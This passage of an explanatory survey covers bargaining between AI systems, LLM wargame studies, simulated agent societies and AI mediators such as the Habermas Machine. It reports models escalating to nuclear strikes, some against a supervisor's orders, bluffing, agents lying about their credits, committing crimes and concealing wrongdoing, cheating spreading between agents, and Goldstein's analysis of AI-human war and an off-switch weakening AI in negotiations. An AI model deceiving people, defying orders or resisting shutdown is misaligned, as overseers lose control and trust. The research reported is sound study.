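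Language models can write programs for games like this, even though their own workings are hard to read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models could predict what such programs would do, and had LLM agents revise their programs over repeated games. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximised the agent's own payoff, and some were deceptive, so being able to read the code didn't rule out deception. Reading the code also helps only if the agent has to run the program it submits.

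### The race to commit first

Even if both sides were certain to keep their promises, they would still have to agree on a settlement. In the dispute over the valley, they could enforce any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7, but A wants a figure near 0.7 and B wants one near 0.5.

Each could try to win this argument by making a binding commitment first. Suppose A can commit to fight unless it gets at least 0.68, and B can commit to fight unless it gets at least 0.48. If neither commits, they agree to give A 0.6. The table shows their payoffs, with A's first.

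| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 0.50, 0.30 (war) | 0.68, 0.32 |
| **A waits** | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.60, 0.40 |

A gains 0.08 by committing if B waits, and loses 0.02 if B also commits. A should therefore commit unless it thinks B is at least 80% likely to commit, and the same holds for B. If each thinks the other is less than 80% likely to commit, both commit and they go to war, even though neither miscalculated.

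A commitment only helps if the other side learns of it before making its own. Each side therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, perhaps before thinking it through. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo named this the commitment races problem. Clifton considers it the main danger that better promises and better inspection can't remove, because agents may still have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Small improvements in credibility could even make matters worse by encouraging more threats.

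One remedy is to attach a condition to the commitment. A and B could each promise that if their demands clash, they will use another procedure to settle the dispute instead of fighting. If that procedure were an enforced lottery with the same odds as the war, they would get 0.6 and 0.4 on average, which is as good as if neither had committed. But they could also disagree about the procedure, and would then need another one to settle that disagreement.

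Another proposal, called a surrogate goal, aims to make threats less harmful when someone carries them out. A designer would build a system to respond to a threat of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it responds to threats against what people care about. A blackmailer could then threaten the harmless act instead, and nobody would suffer if the blackmailer carried it out.

### Would people and AI systems fight?

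Most of this theory assumes two parties of the same kind. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems, and argues that such a conflict would be unusually hard to settle. He assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with people's, reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. Much stronger systems would not need to bargain, and much weaker ones would pose little threat.

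He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Tests of AI abilities don't show how likely each side is to win, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. People and AI systems might also analyse the same evidence differently. Many people might refuse to believe that an AI system could be a serious opponent.

Goldstein also expects AI systems to grow stronger over time, sometimes suddenly, so people would have little reason to trust a deal made today. Some of the obvious deals would also shift the balance of power. Agreeing to an off-switch would weaken AI systems in every later negotiation, and agreeing to let AI systems improve themselves would weaken people.

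Finally, he thinks such a war would be hard to limit. Human armies have sometimes kept to limits that both sides could easily recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no cities, territory or civilians, so there would be fewer obvious limits of this kind.

Goldstein presents this as a danger even if both sides play their best strategy, but some of his reasons don't fit that claim. By Fearon's definition, fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate. If people and AI systems analysed the same facts differently, or if people were overconfident, at least one side would not be fully rational. The danger might still be real, but better reasoning would reduce it.

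The argument about limits is also open to doubt. In Goldstein's example, both sides do best if both fight a limited war, and neither gains by escalating alone. They are in the same position as the two diners who want to meet, and could agree on limits by talking. Fearon makes this point about similar games between states. Talking would help less if neither side could check whether the other was keeping to the limits, or if escalating first brought an advantage, but those are different problems from a shortage of natural stopping places.

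The argument from shifting power is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on mistakes by either side. But it is in tension with Goldstein's assumption of roughly equal power, because that equality might be brief if AI abilities grow as suddenly as he fears. Goldstein also models AI systems as one side, although many of them might work for people or for one another's rivals. He replies that AI systems wouldn't need a government to fight, since rebels in civil wars often start without one.

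He proposes measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions. A cap would directly slow the shift in power. But giving AI systems political rights could itself shift power towards them, which is the problem he identifies with other bargains.

### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave in simulated international crises by putting several in charge of imaginary countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. Tests in 2025 on twelve newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, gave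 similar results, and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the details of the scenario. All these models are now old.

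*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes a more elaborate test, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

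In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets. The only exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2. This count may be slightly too high, because it covers every action above a certain point on Payne's scale, and two of those actions are threats. The 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to nuclear signalling, a milder step that both sides also took in 95% of the games.

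Eight of the 30 actions involved surrendering or making a concession, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

The models often did not do what they had announced. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but went further than announced 70% of the time at middle levels. Bluffing also caused the kind of mistake that Fearon describes. In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly did less than it had threatened, so Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2's latest warning was another bluff. GPT-5.2 then launched several nuclear strikes.

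Whether the game had a deadline made a large difference to who won. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suggests that safety training had made the model reluctant to escalate but had not ruled escalation out. But the games with deadlines also used different stories, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

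### How much the rules produced the result

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A side won outright once it was far enough ahead. Threats to destroy cities had their full effect only after one side had escalated to tactical nuclear use, which gave both sides another reason to go that far.

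One side's gain was always the other's loss, and every game had a winner. Fighting wore down both armies, but the final result depended on territory. The games therefore had no equivalent of the bargaining range, because under the scoring no division would have left both sides better off than fighting on. A player trying to win such a game has little reason to make a concession, so the fact that no model made one is weak evidence about how these models would treat a real compromise.

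The instructions pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, they warned that allies would desert a leader who backed down. In another, they told both sides that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In a third, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything.

Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

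No people played the same game, so the results can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* points out that all the games were in English, and other research has found that the values a model expresses can change with the language of the prompt.

But the rules can't explain the differences between models. In the scenario about wavering allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one was slowly losing ground.

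## Laws, leaders and shared resources in societies of AI agents

Unlike two countries that distrust each other's promises, people who live together often have a court to enforce deals, along with laws, leaders and penalties. Such institutions might help AI agents too, and researchers have begun to test this by giving groups of LLM agents a simulated lake to fish or town to govern.

### The fishing problem

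A common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, a pasture or groundwater, is hard to keep people away from, and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. Suppose eight people fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish, and the fish they leave double by the next month, up to that limit. If the lake is full and each person catches 6.25 tons, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100. The table compares this with what happens if each person tries to catch 8 tons.

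| Month | Fish in the lake, at 6.25 tons each | Total catch | Fish in the lake, at 8 tons each | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 64 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 72 | 64 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

After three months the second group has caught 144 tons, less than the first group's 150, and has no fish left.

Each person still has a reason to take more. If one of them catches an extra ton, the lake holds 2 tons less the next month. To let it recover, the eight must together catch 2 tons less, or a quarter of a ton each. The person who overfished still gains three quarters of a ton overall, while the other seven lose 1.75 tons between them, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with eight players. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin called this kind of situation the tragedy of the commons, and he saw private ownership or government control as the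 solutions.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had managed without either. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers used to fight over the best spots. Their cooperative then listed the spots, and each September the fishers drew lots for where to start. Every day each boat moved one spot along, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Anyone who cheated would run into the person whose turn it was, so the fishers could enforce the rule themselves.

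In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom compared groups that had maintained a shared resource for generations with groups that had failed to. The lasting groups usually had clear limits on who could use the resource. Their rules suited local conditions, and most users had a say in changing them. The users, or people who answered to them, watched for cheating. Penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders, and members had an easy way to settle disputes. Governments accepted the groups' right to make their own rules, and large systems were made up of small groups within bigger ones.

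These patterns don't prove that any particular rule caused a group's success. But in laboratory experiments by Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker, people overused a shared resource less when they could talk to one another, and did best when they could also agree on their own penalties.

### An election at the lake

In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which LLM agents shared a resource such as a lake. The agents could talk between harvests but had no leader. The researchers tested 15 models on three kinds of resource, and the resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations, according to a summary in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026). Those models are now old, but later researchers have built on the simulation.

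*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to a simulation of agents fishing from a shared lake. The new version, AgentElect, runs in monthly rounds of five phases. Most groups had eight agents and a lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, the fish left in the lake multiplied by a random number between 1 and 3, so a catch of 6.25 tons per agent was sustainable on average but not in every month.

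1. Each candidate wrote an agenda with principles, fishing quotas and a plan for enforcing them.
2. The voters read the agendas in random order and voted. The candidate with the most votes won, even without a majority.
3. Every agent decided privately how much to catch. It could see the winning agenda, but nothing forced it to comply.
4. The leader saw the true catches and wrote a report on them, and then all the agents discussed what to do next.
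5. Each agent noted lessons for the following month.

A run ended after six months, or earlier if the lake held less than 5 tons.

In groups with elections, four of the eight agents were candidates and the other four voted. The candidates had instructions on how to weigh their own catch against everyone else's. An altruistic leader was told to give up its own catch to help others, and a prosocial leader to aim for everyone to do well, including itself. An individualistic leader was told to consider only its own catch, and a competitive leader to aim for the others to catch less as well. Other groups had one leader of a fixed type for the whole run, or no leader.

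Faulkner and colleagues report that, over 640 runs with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, elected leadership raised welfare (the group's total catch) by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with having no leader. A plain average of the eight settings in their results gives smaller gains of about 43% and 58%, so the reported figures probably use a different weighting. Compared with fixed leaders, elected ones raised welfare by 16.7% and survival time by 35.5%.

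The table shows the results for eight GPT-4o agents told to be honest. In the last column, 1 means every agent caught the same amount.

| Leadership | Total catch, in tons | Months survived, out of 6 | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
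| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |

Elections seem to have helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out. The average for fixed leaders includes the groups with a competitive leader, which usually emptied the lake in the first month. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader had a larger total catch than the average for groups with elected leaders in seven of the eight settings, so a group that already knew which agent was prosocial would usually have done better to appoint it.

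The voters rarely chose badly. In groups with one candidate of each type, the altruistic and prosocial candidates typically got three or four votes, and the competitive one often got none. But the choice was easy, because at least one selfish candidate stated its aim openly. This individualistic candidate's agenda began with "Maximize Personal Gain", even though its instructions allowed it to mislead the voters. A human politician with that aim would probably hide it. When GPT-4.1 agents were allowed to deceive, groups of eight with an elected leader had a catch only 5% larger than that of leaderless groups, and they survived no longer.

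The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a leader from that of a written plan, because the leaderless groups had no agenda or report. Gemini's leaderless groups survived for 5.9 months on average when told to be honest, but caught only 114 tons, compared with 213 for elected groups. They may have lacked a quota based on how much they could safely take. The groups also had different members. An elected group contained four agents with special personalities, some of them selfish, while a fixed-leader group contained one. Drawing the leader by lot from the same four candidates would show what the vote itself adds.

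The best type of leader may also depend on the task. Faulkner and colleagues mention an earlier simulation, Port of Mars, in which less altruistic leaders kept a colony alive longer. The researchers who ran it suggested that selfish leaders were better at pressing others to contribute.

### Five towns

Managing a town involves many such problems at once. In May 2026 the company Emergence AI published results from Emergence World, a simulation of small towns run by LLM agents. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in June in their paper *Emergence World*. They ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. Every town had the same ten roles, such as explorer and resource strategist.

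Agents constantly lost energy and died when it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Agents could earn these by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Any agent could propose a law at the town hall, and it passed if 70% of the agents supported it. The proposer counted as a supporter, so in a full town of ten, a proposal needed six more votes. A successful proposal could change the constitution, add a new tool or remove an agent.

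Agents could also punch one another, steal credits and burn buildings. They were told in their instructions that this was illegal, but nobody enforced the law. Victims could file a complaint at the police station, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that complaints had no effect. The towns therefore had a way to make laws but lacked the penalties that Ostrom found in lasting human groups.

The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own summary.

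| Town | Crimes | Agents alive after 15 days | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within about 4 days) | few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | no votes |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | the most disagreement |

The GPT-5-mini town was peaceful, but its agents didn't do what they needed to do to survive. They made proposals but never voted on them.

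The Claude town adopted twelve measures on its first day, including a tax on inactivity, and added 32 articles to its constitution in all. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. It's impossible to tell from the vote counts whether the agents agreed because the proposals were good or because copies of one model tend to think alike and conform.

The town without crime also had the most confirmed lies. Its agents told neighbours they had run out of credits and would shut down, when records showed they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such claims there, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. There were fewer separate lies, because a claim sent to five neighbours counted five times. Akkil and colleagues used a Gemini model to find the lies, and it may have missed some in the Gemini town.

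### Claude agents in mixed company

Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but none in a town of their own. Emergence AI draws its strongest conclusion from this result, suggesting that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

A single agent, Kade, committed the thefts. One of its neighbours was Flora, a Gemini agent that set 56 fires during the run. After Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole its credits twice. These were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none. A Claude agent may therefore retaliate under severe provocation, but the episode is weak evidence that Kade had adopted its neighbours' norms.

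The Grok agents showed a larger change in the opposite direction. Offences made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues think that more peaceful neighbours may have restrained them. But the Grok agents didn't have all the same roles in both towns. In the Grok town, one of them was the "conflict mediator", instructed to "manufacture productive conflict" by means that included physical confrontation. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent had that role. The role can't explain the whole difference, since the Gemini agent committed only three offences in it, while a Grok agent with another role in the Grok town offended in 3.6% of its actions. A fair test would compare the same model in the same role in both towns.

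Crime in the mixed town also levelled off, but seven of the ten agents were dead by then, so this may not reflect growing restraint. The number of crimes is uncertain because the company counts 352, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

All these figures come from one representative run per town. The researchers ran each set-up several times and say that the general pattern held while the numbers varied. They do not claim to rank the models, and the company says of its main findings, "We do not present these as causal claims". The headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, goes further than the researchers do.

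### Running the Grok town again

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the simulation from its published prompts and records, then ran it 79 times with ten agents on a newer Grok model. Each run lasted two or three simulated days.

Runs with the same rules ended very differently. In one set of five, the number of crimes ranged from 2 to 123. A single run per town is therefore weak evidence of how much crime to expect, at least with Grok agents.

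The agent with the conflict role committed 90% of the crimes in one study and 86% in another. The original towns all used the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the differences between them. But the amount of crime in a town may depend heavily on one paragraph of instructions to one agent.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues also added the penalties that the original towns lacked. Victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and the offender was punished at once if the report could be proved. The agent with the conflict role received 54 of the 57 punishments. After a punishment, an agent typically waited one hour before its next crime. In its reasoning, the agent with the conflict role treated a report as more conflict, which its instructions told it to create.

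Penalties may have worked better on the other nine agents. These agents committed 28 crimes over five runs when witnesses had to prove a crime, and 11 when a complete record of every action made proof certain. The agents also read in their instructions that proof was certain, so the statement may have deterred them as much as the record did. A small penalty could change what Ostrom's fishers did because they cared about their income and reputation, but an agent whose instructions reward the offence has no such reason to respond to a penalty.

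When the program blocked criminal actions, there was no crime, as one would expect. The researchers designed the blocking system, so they have an interest in showing that punishment isn't enough.

### Leaders and norms in less controlled settings

The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, gives agents from several companies their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal. It began with four agents and had 27 by the time of *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026). Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer and compares it to a field site. Nobody reruns the same week under different conditions, so observers can see what agents sometimes do but can seldom tell why they do it.

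On day 279 the organisers told the agents to elect a leader to choose the week's goal. The agents planned an online ballot but never published it, so they voted in the chat, where each could approve several candidates. Three candidates tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff by seven votes to one, and a second election four days later by nine to none. This account comes from AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, a Claude-written summary that carries a warning about possible errors.

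In July 2026 the organisers asked another group, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to train a leader. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* reports that the agents first chose a model too small to use the Village's tools. At the organisers' urging they switched to the much larger Kimi K2.6, which they trained on 22 examples of how a leader should write. The leader chose a project, a dashboard of Village statistics, and pushed the others through 20 hours of work on it, writing partly in capital letters. They could have voted it out at any time, but they praised it to the end. The leader had told them never to pause, which may have left them no chance to reconsider. This happened only once, so it may not be typical.

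Agents in the rebuilt Grok town were also slow to use their votes against wrongdoers. In some runs, one of three organisations controlled the town's records, hid its own agents' crimes and had innocent agents punished. The victims' repeated complaints all failed, but no agent proposed removing a member of that organisation. Removal votes do sometimes happen, as in Emergence World, where an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

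Norms last only if newcomers learn them, and the Village's agents are bad at passing them on. Kozobarich found that the agents wrote onboarding guides but didn't direct newcomers to them, and that they kept rediscovering lessons they had already written down. Each agent repeatedly shortens the summary that serves as its memory, so it can remember a conclusion but forget the doubts about it.

Bad habits can spread quickly among AI agents. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on maths problems. Some learned to cheat, the cheating suddenly spread through the group, and other agents then tried to counter it.

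Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is much larger. It soon had about 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people were behind them and that a person could easily post as an agent. Ming Li and colleagues analysed the site's posts in February and found that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to others, and that no agent gained lasting influence. A large number of replies and upvotes is therefore poor evidence that the agents influence one another. Agents may have copied the majority more readily in the experiments because they had to choose from a few options while looking at everyone else's choices, whereas a Moltbook agent reads a few posts and can write about anything.

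### Can the members predict the society?

Akkil and colleagues argue that safety has to be a property of the whole population, because an agent that behaves well in one group may behave badly in another. This is clearly true in a weak form, since a group can come to harm even when no member attacks or steals from another. Eight people who each catch 8 tons of fish empty the lake without attacking anyone. The GPT-5-mini agents all died, although they would have passed almost any test for violence or theft.

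The towns give less support to the stronger claim that tests of a group's members do little to predict how they will behave together. Of the single-model towns, the Gemini town had the most crimes. Gemini agents also committed more than 90% of the crimes in the mixed town, where the two Claude agents committed hardly any. Someone who had seen only the single-model towns could have guessed that the Gemini agents would cause the most trouble in the mixed town, but would have expected far more crime from the Grok agents than they committed.

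Testing a single agent might also reveal some of the ways other agents affect its behaviour. A researcher could simulate a neighbour that repeatedly burns Kade's home and see whether Kade steals. This could show how Kade responds to arson, but not how often Kade will meet an arsonist, which depends on who else lives in the town and what the rules allow.

None of these studies tested the agents alone first. Researchers could do that, use the results to predict the number of crimes in a mixed town, and then run the town to check the prediction. They would need many runs because crime varies so much between runs.

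## AI mediators and AI proxies in human decisions

AI systems also take part in decisions that people make together. An AI mediator drafts proposals for a whole group but does not decide. An AI proxy speaks or votes for one person. On the village hall committee, a mediator might read all five members' views on the roof and write a plan for them to vote on. A proxy might cast the treasurer's vote when she is on holiday.

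The difference matters most when the system makes a mistake. If a mediator writes a bad plan, the members can read it and vote it down, but if a proxy misunderstands the treasurer, its vote still counts as hers and she may never find out.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works with groups of about five people, who never talk to one another directly.

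1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method and shows the group the statements that do best.
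5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way. The members rank them, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes per question. Together, the prediction and the count simulate an election before anyone sees a statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The predictions came from a small, now old model that the researchers had trained on earlier participants' rankings. It predicted people's choices better than a much larger general-purpose model of the time.

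The rule for combining rankings affects who gets their way. Suppose the system predicts, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much each of five members would like each of two statements.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | Eve | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Statement 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Three members prefer the first statement, so it wins under any rule that follows the majority, including the Schulze method. The second wins if the system compares average scores or only the least satisfied member's scores. An earlier version of the system used scores like these. The designers switched to rankings to avoid comparing people's feelings or rewarding exaggeration, and relied on the critiques to give the minority a second chance.

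### What the 2024 trial found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

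The machine's statements were longer than the human mediators', averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions. The human mediators were not professionals and had no round of critiques to work with, so this doesn't show that the machine would outperform an experienced mediator.

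Critiques improved the statements. In three more sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might like a revision only because they worked on it, so the researchers also tested a version of the machine that ignored the critiques, and members ranked its statements lower.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. But it also seemed to rise when members preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from a good mediator, whether human or AI.

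Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. By the researchers' measure, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Members' own views more often moved toward the majority, which grew in about 30% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

All these groups were small, but a town might want to consult a thousand residents. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing them into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could check the statement at every level. However, if each level simply adopted its majority's view, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents, could decide for the whole town. The machine does more than that, so the effect should be weaker,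 but a town would need to test for it.

### Showing the disagreement instead

A single statement on behalf of a group can hide its divisions. Polis, an online consultation tool, is designed to show them. Participants post short statements and vote on other people's. The software then groups participants who vote alike and identifies the statements on which the groups agree or disagree.

| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Everyone |
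|---|---|---|---|
| Charge cars to enter the town centre | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Close the library on Mondays | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Run a later night bus | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An ordinary poll would show equal support for the charge and for closing the library. Polis would show that only the charge separates the two groups, and that both want the bus. Polis leaves the residents to decide what to do. Because it works from votes, it makes little use of the reasons people give. Language models could summarise those reasons, but *Agora* (2026) notes the concern that this would give too much power to whoever controls the interpretation.

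*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed an option between a single statement and a map of votes. The system writes a short list of statements that represents the group's views in proportion to how many people support them. If there are n people and k statements, each statement represents n/k people.

Suppose ten villagers discuss a bypass that eight of them want and two don't. The list has five statements, so the system matches two villagers to each. Everyone gives 4 points to any statement on their own side and 0 to any statement on the other side.

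- With five statements for the bypass, both opponents end up with a statement they give 0. There are enough of them to deserve one statement, and they could agree on one, so the list is unfair to them.
- With one statement for and four against, only two supporters can have the statement they like. The other six are left with statements they give 0, so the list is unfair to them.
- With four statements for and one against, everyone has a statement they give 4, and nobody has a complaint.

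Fish and colleagues call the requirement balanced justified representation. A list fails if some group of at least n/k people could all give a certain score to a new statement, while each of them gives a lower score to the statement they have. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), a follow-up, points out that without matching equal numbers of people to each statement, a list could give two opposing views equal space whatever their support. In the example, all eight supporters could share one statement while the two opponents had four.

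The method asks a language model for the statement that some pair of villagers would rate highest, counting the lower of their two ratings. It assigns the statement to that pair, sets them aside and repeats the process with the rest. If a group of two or more villagers could all give 4 to some statement, at least one of them will end up with a statement they rate 4 or higher. When the method sets aside the first member of the group, the whole group is still available, so the model could have offered the one they could all give 4. Both members of the chosen pair, including the group member, must therefore give at least 4 to the statement it chose.

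The guarantee is modest because a list meets it if just one member of each such group is satisfied. It also assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's scores correctly, which no real model does. Fish and colleagues therefore tested the method on abortion policy. They turned the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements and asked another 100 people how well their assigned statement captured their view. Eighty-four answered "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one gave a rating below "well".

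### Who frames the agreement?

The person who set the agenda for the friends' workshop had power because he chose every proposal. A mediator that writes all the candidate statements has similar power, and its developer decides how it is trained. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the goal the system maximises and the rule for combining views all reflect someone's idea of what deliberation is for. Another critic, Volpe, objects to the Habermas Machine's goal of finding agreement because, in Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to produce it.

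Some details of the system support the first objection. The developers prevented exact duplicates but took no other steps to make the candidates diverse. The predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or who differ from those the model learned from, so their simulated votes could go to the wrong statement.

Tessler and colleagues reply that members rank and criticise the statements and don't have to accept the result. They also found that 96% of the statements fell within the range of the group's own opinions, on a scale from one side of the question to the other. Human mediators have opinions too, and outside raters thought their statements were more likely than the AI's to reflect the writer's own view. In answer to Volpe, they say that a statement can record what the group still disagrees about.

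The researchers also checked whether the machine had pushed people to one side. They had 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, discuss nine issues in small groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't move. Groups whose statements leaned towards one side moved slightly more towards that side. This link was weak enough to be chance, but a small push remains possible.

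These replies are weaker against the worry that the machine defines what the dispute is about. Rating candidate statements from "agree" to "disagree" can't reveal a consideration that all of them leave out. A member can raise it in a critique, but only after noticing that it is missing. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting members see and correct the predicted rankings, but don't settle who should train and run such a system. A council could also vote on statements from several developers' models together, though different models often make the same errors.

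Agreement may also be the wrong measure of success. Many researchers who study deliberation look for "meta-consensus", in which people share an understanding of how the reasons bear on the options, even if they still want different things. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) measures this with an index. For each pair of people, it takes the correlation between their views on the reasons and the correlation between their rankings of the policies, then finds the gap between the two. The group's score is 1 minus twice the average gap, so an average gap of 0.3 gives a score of 0.4. A score of 1 means that people agree about policies exactly as much as they agree about reasons. The 2024 trial measured endorsement and agreement, so it doesn't show whether the groups moved closer to meta-consensus.

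### Delegate or trustee?

The designer of an AI proxy has to decide whether it should act as a delegate, who repeats the wishes of the people they represent, or as a trustee, who judges what is in those people's interests, even if they would disagree. Politicians have argued about this choice for centuries. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774, telling them that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

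Suppose Ben is away when the village votes on a local tax to repair the hall. He dislikes taxes, so a delegate would vote no. A trustee might vote yes because Ben uses the hall every week and will miss it if it closes.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, simulated both roles with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, which are now old. A model first wrote descriptions of 100 imaginary Americans. As a delegate, the AI predicted how each would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores with a weight α for the future:

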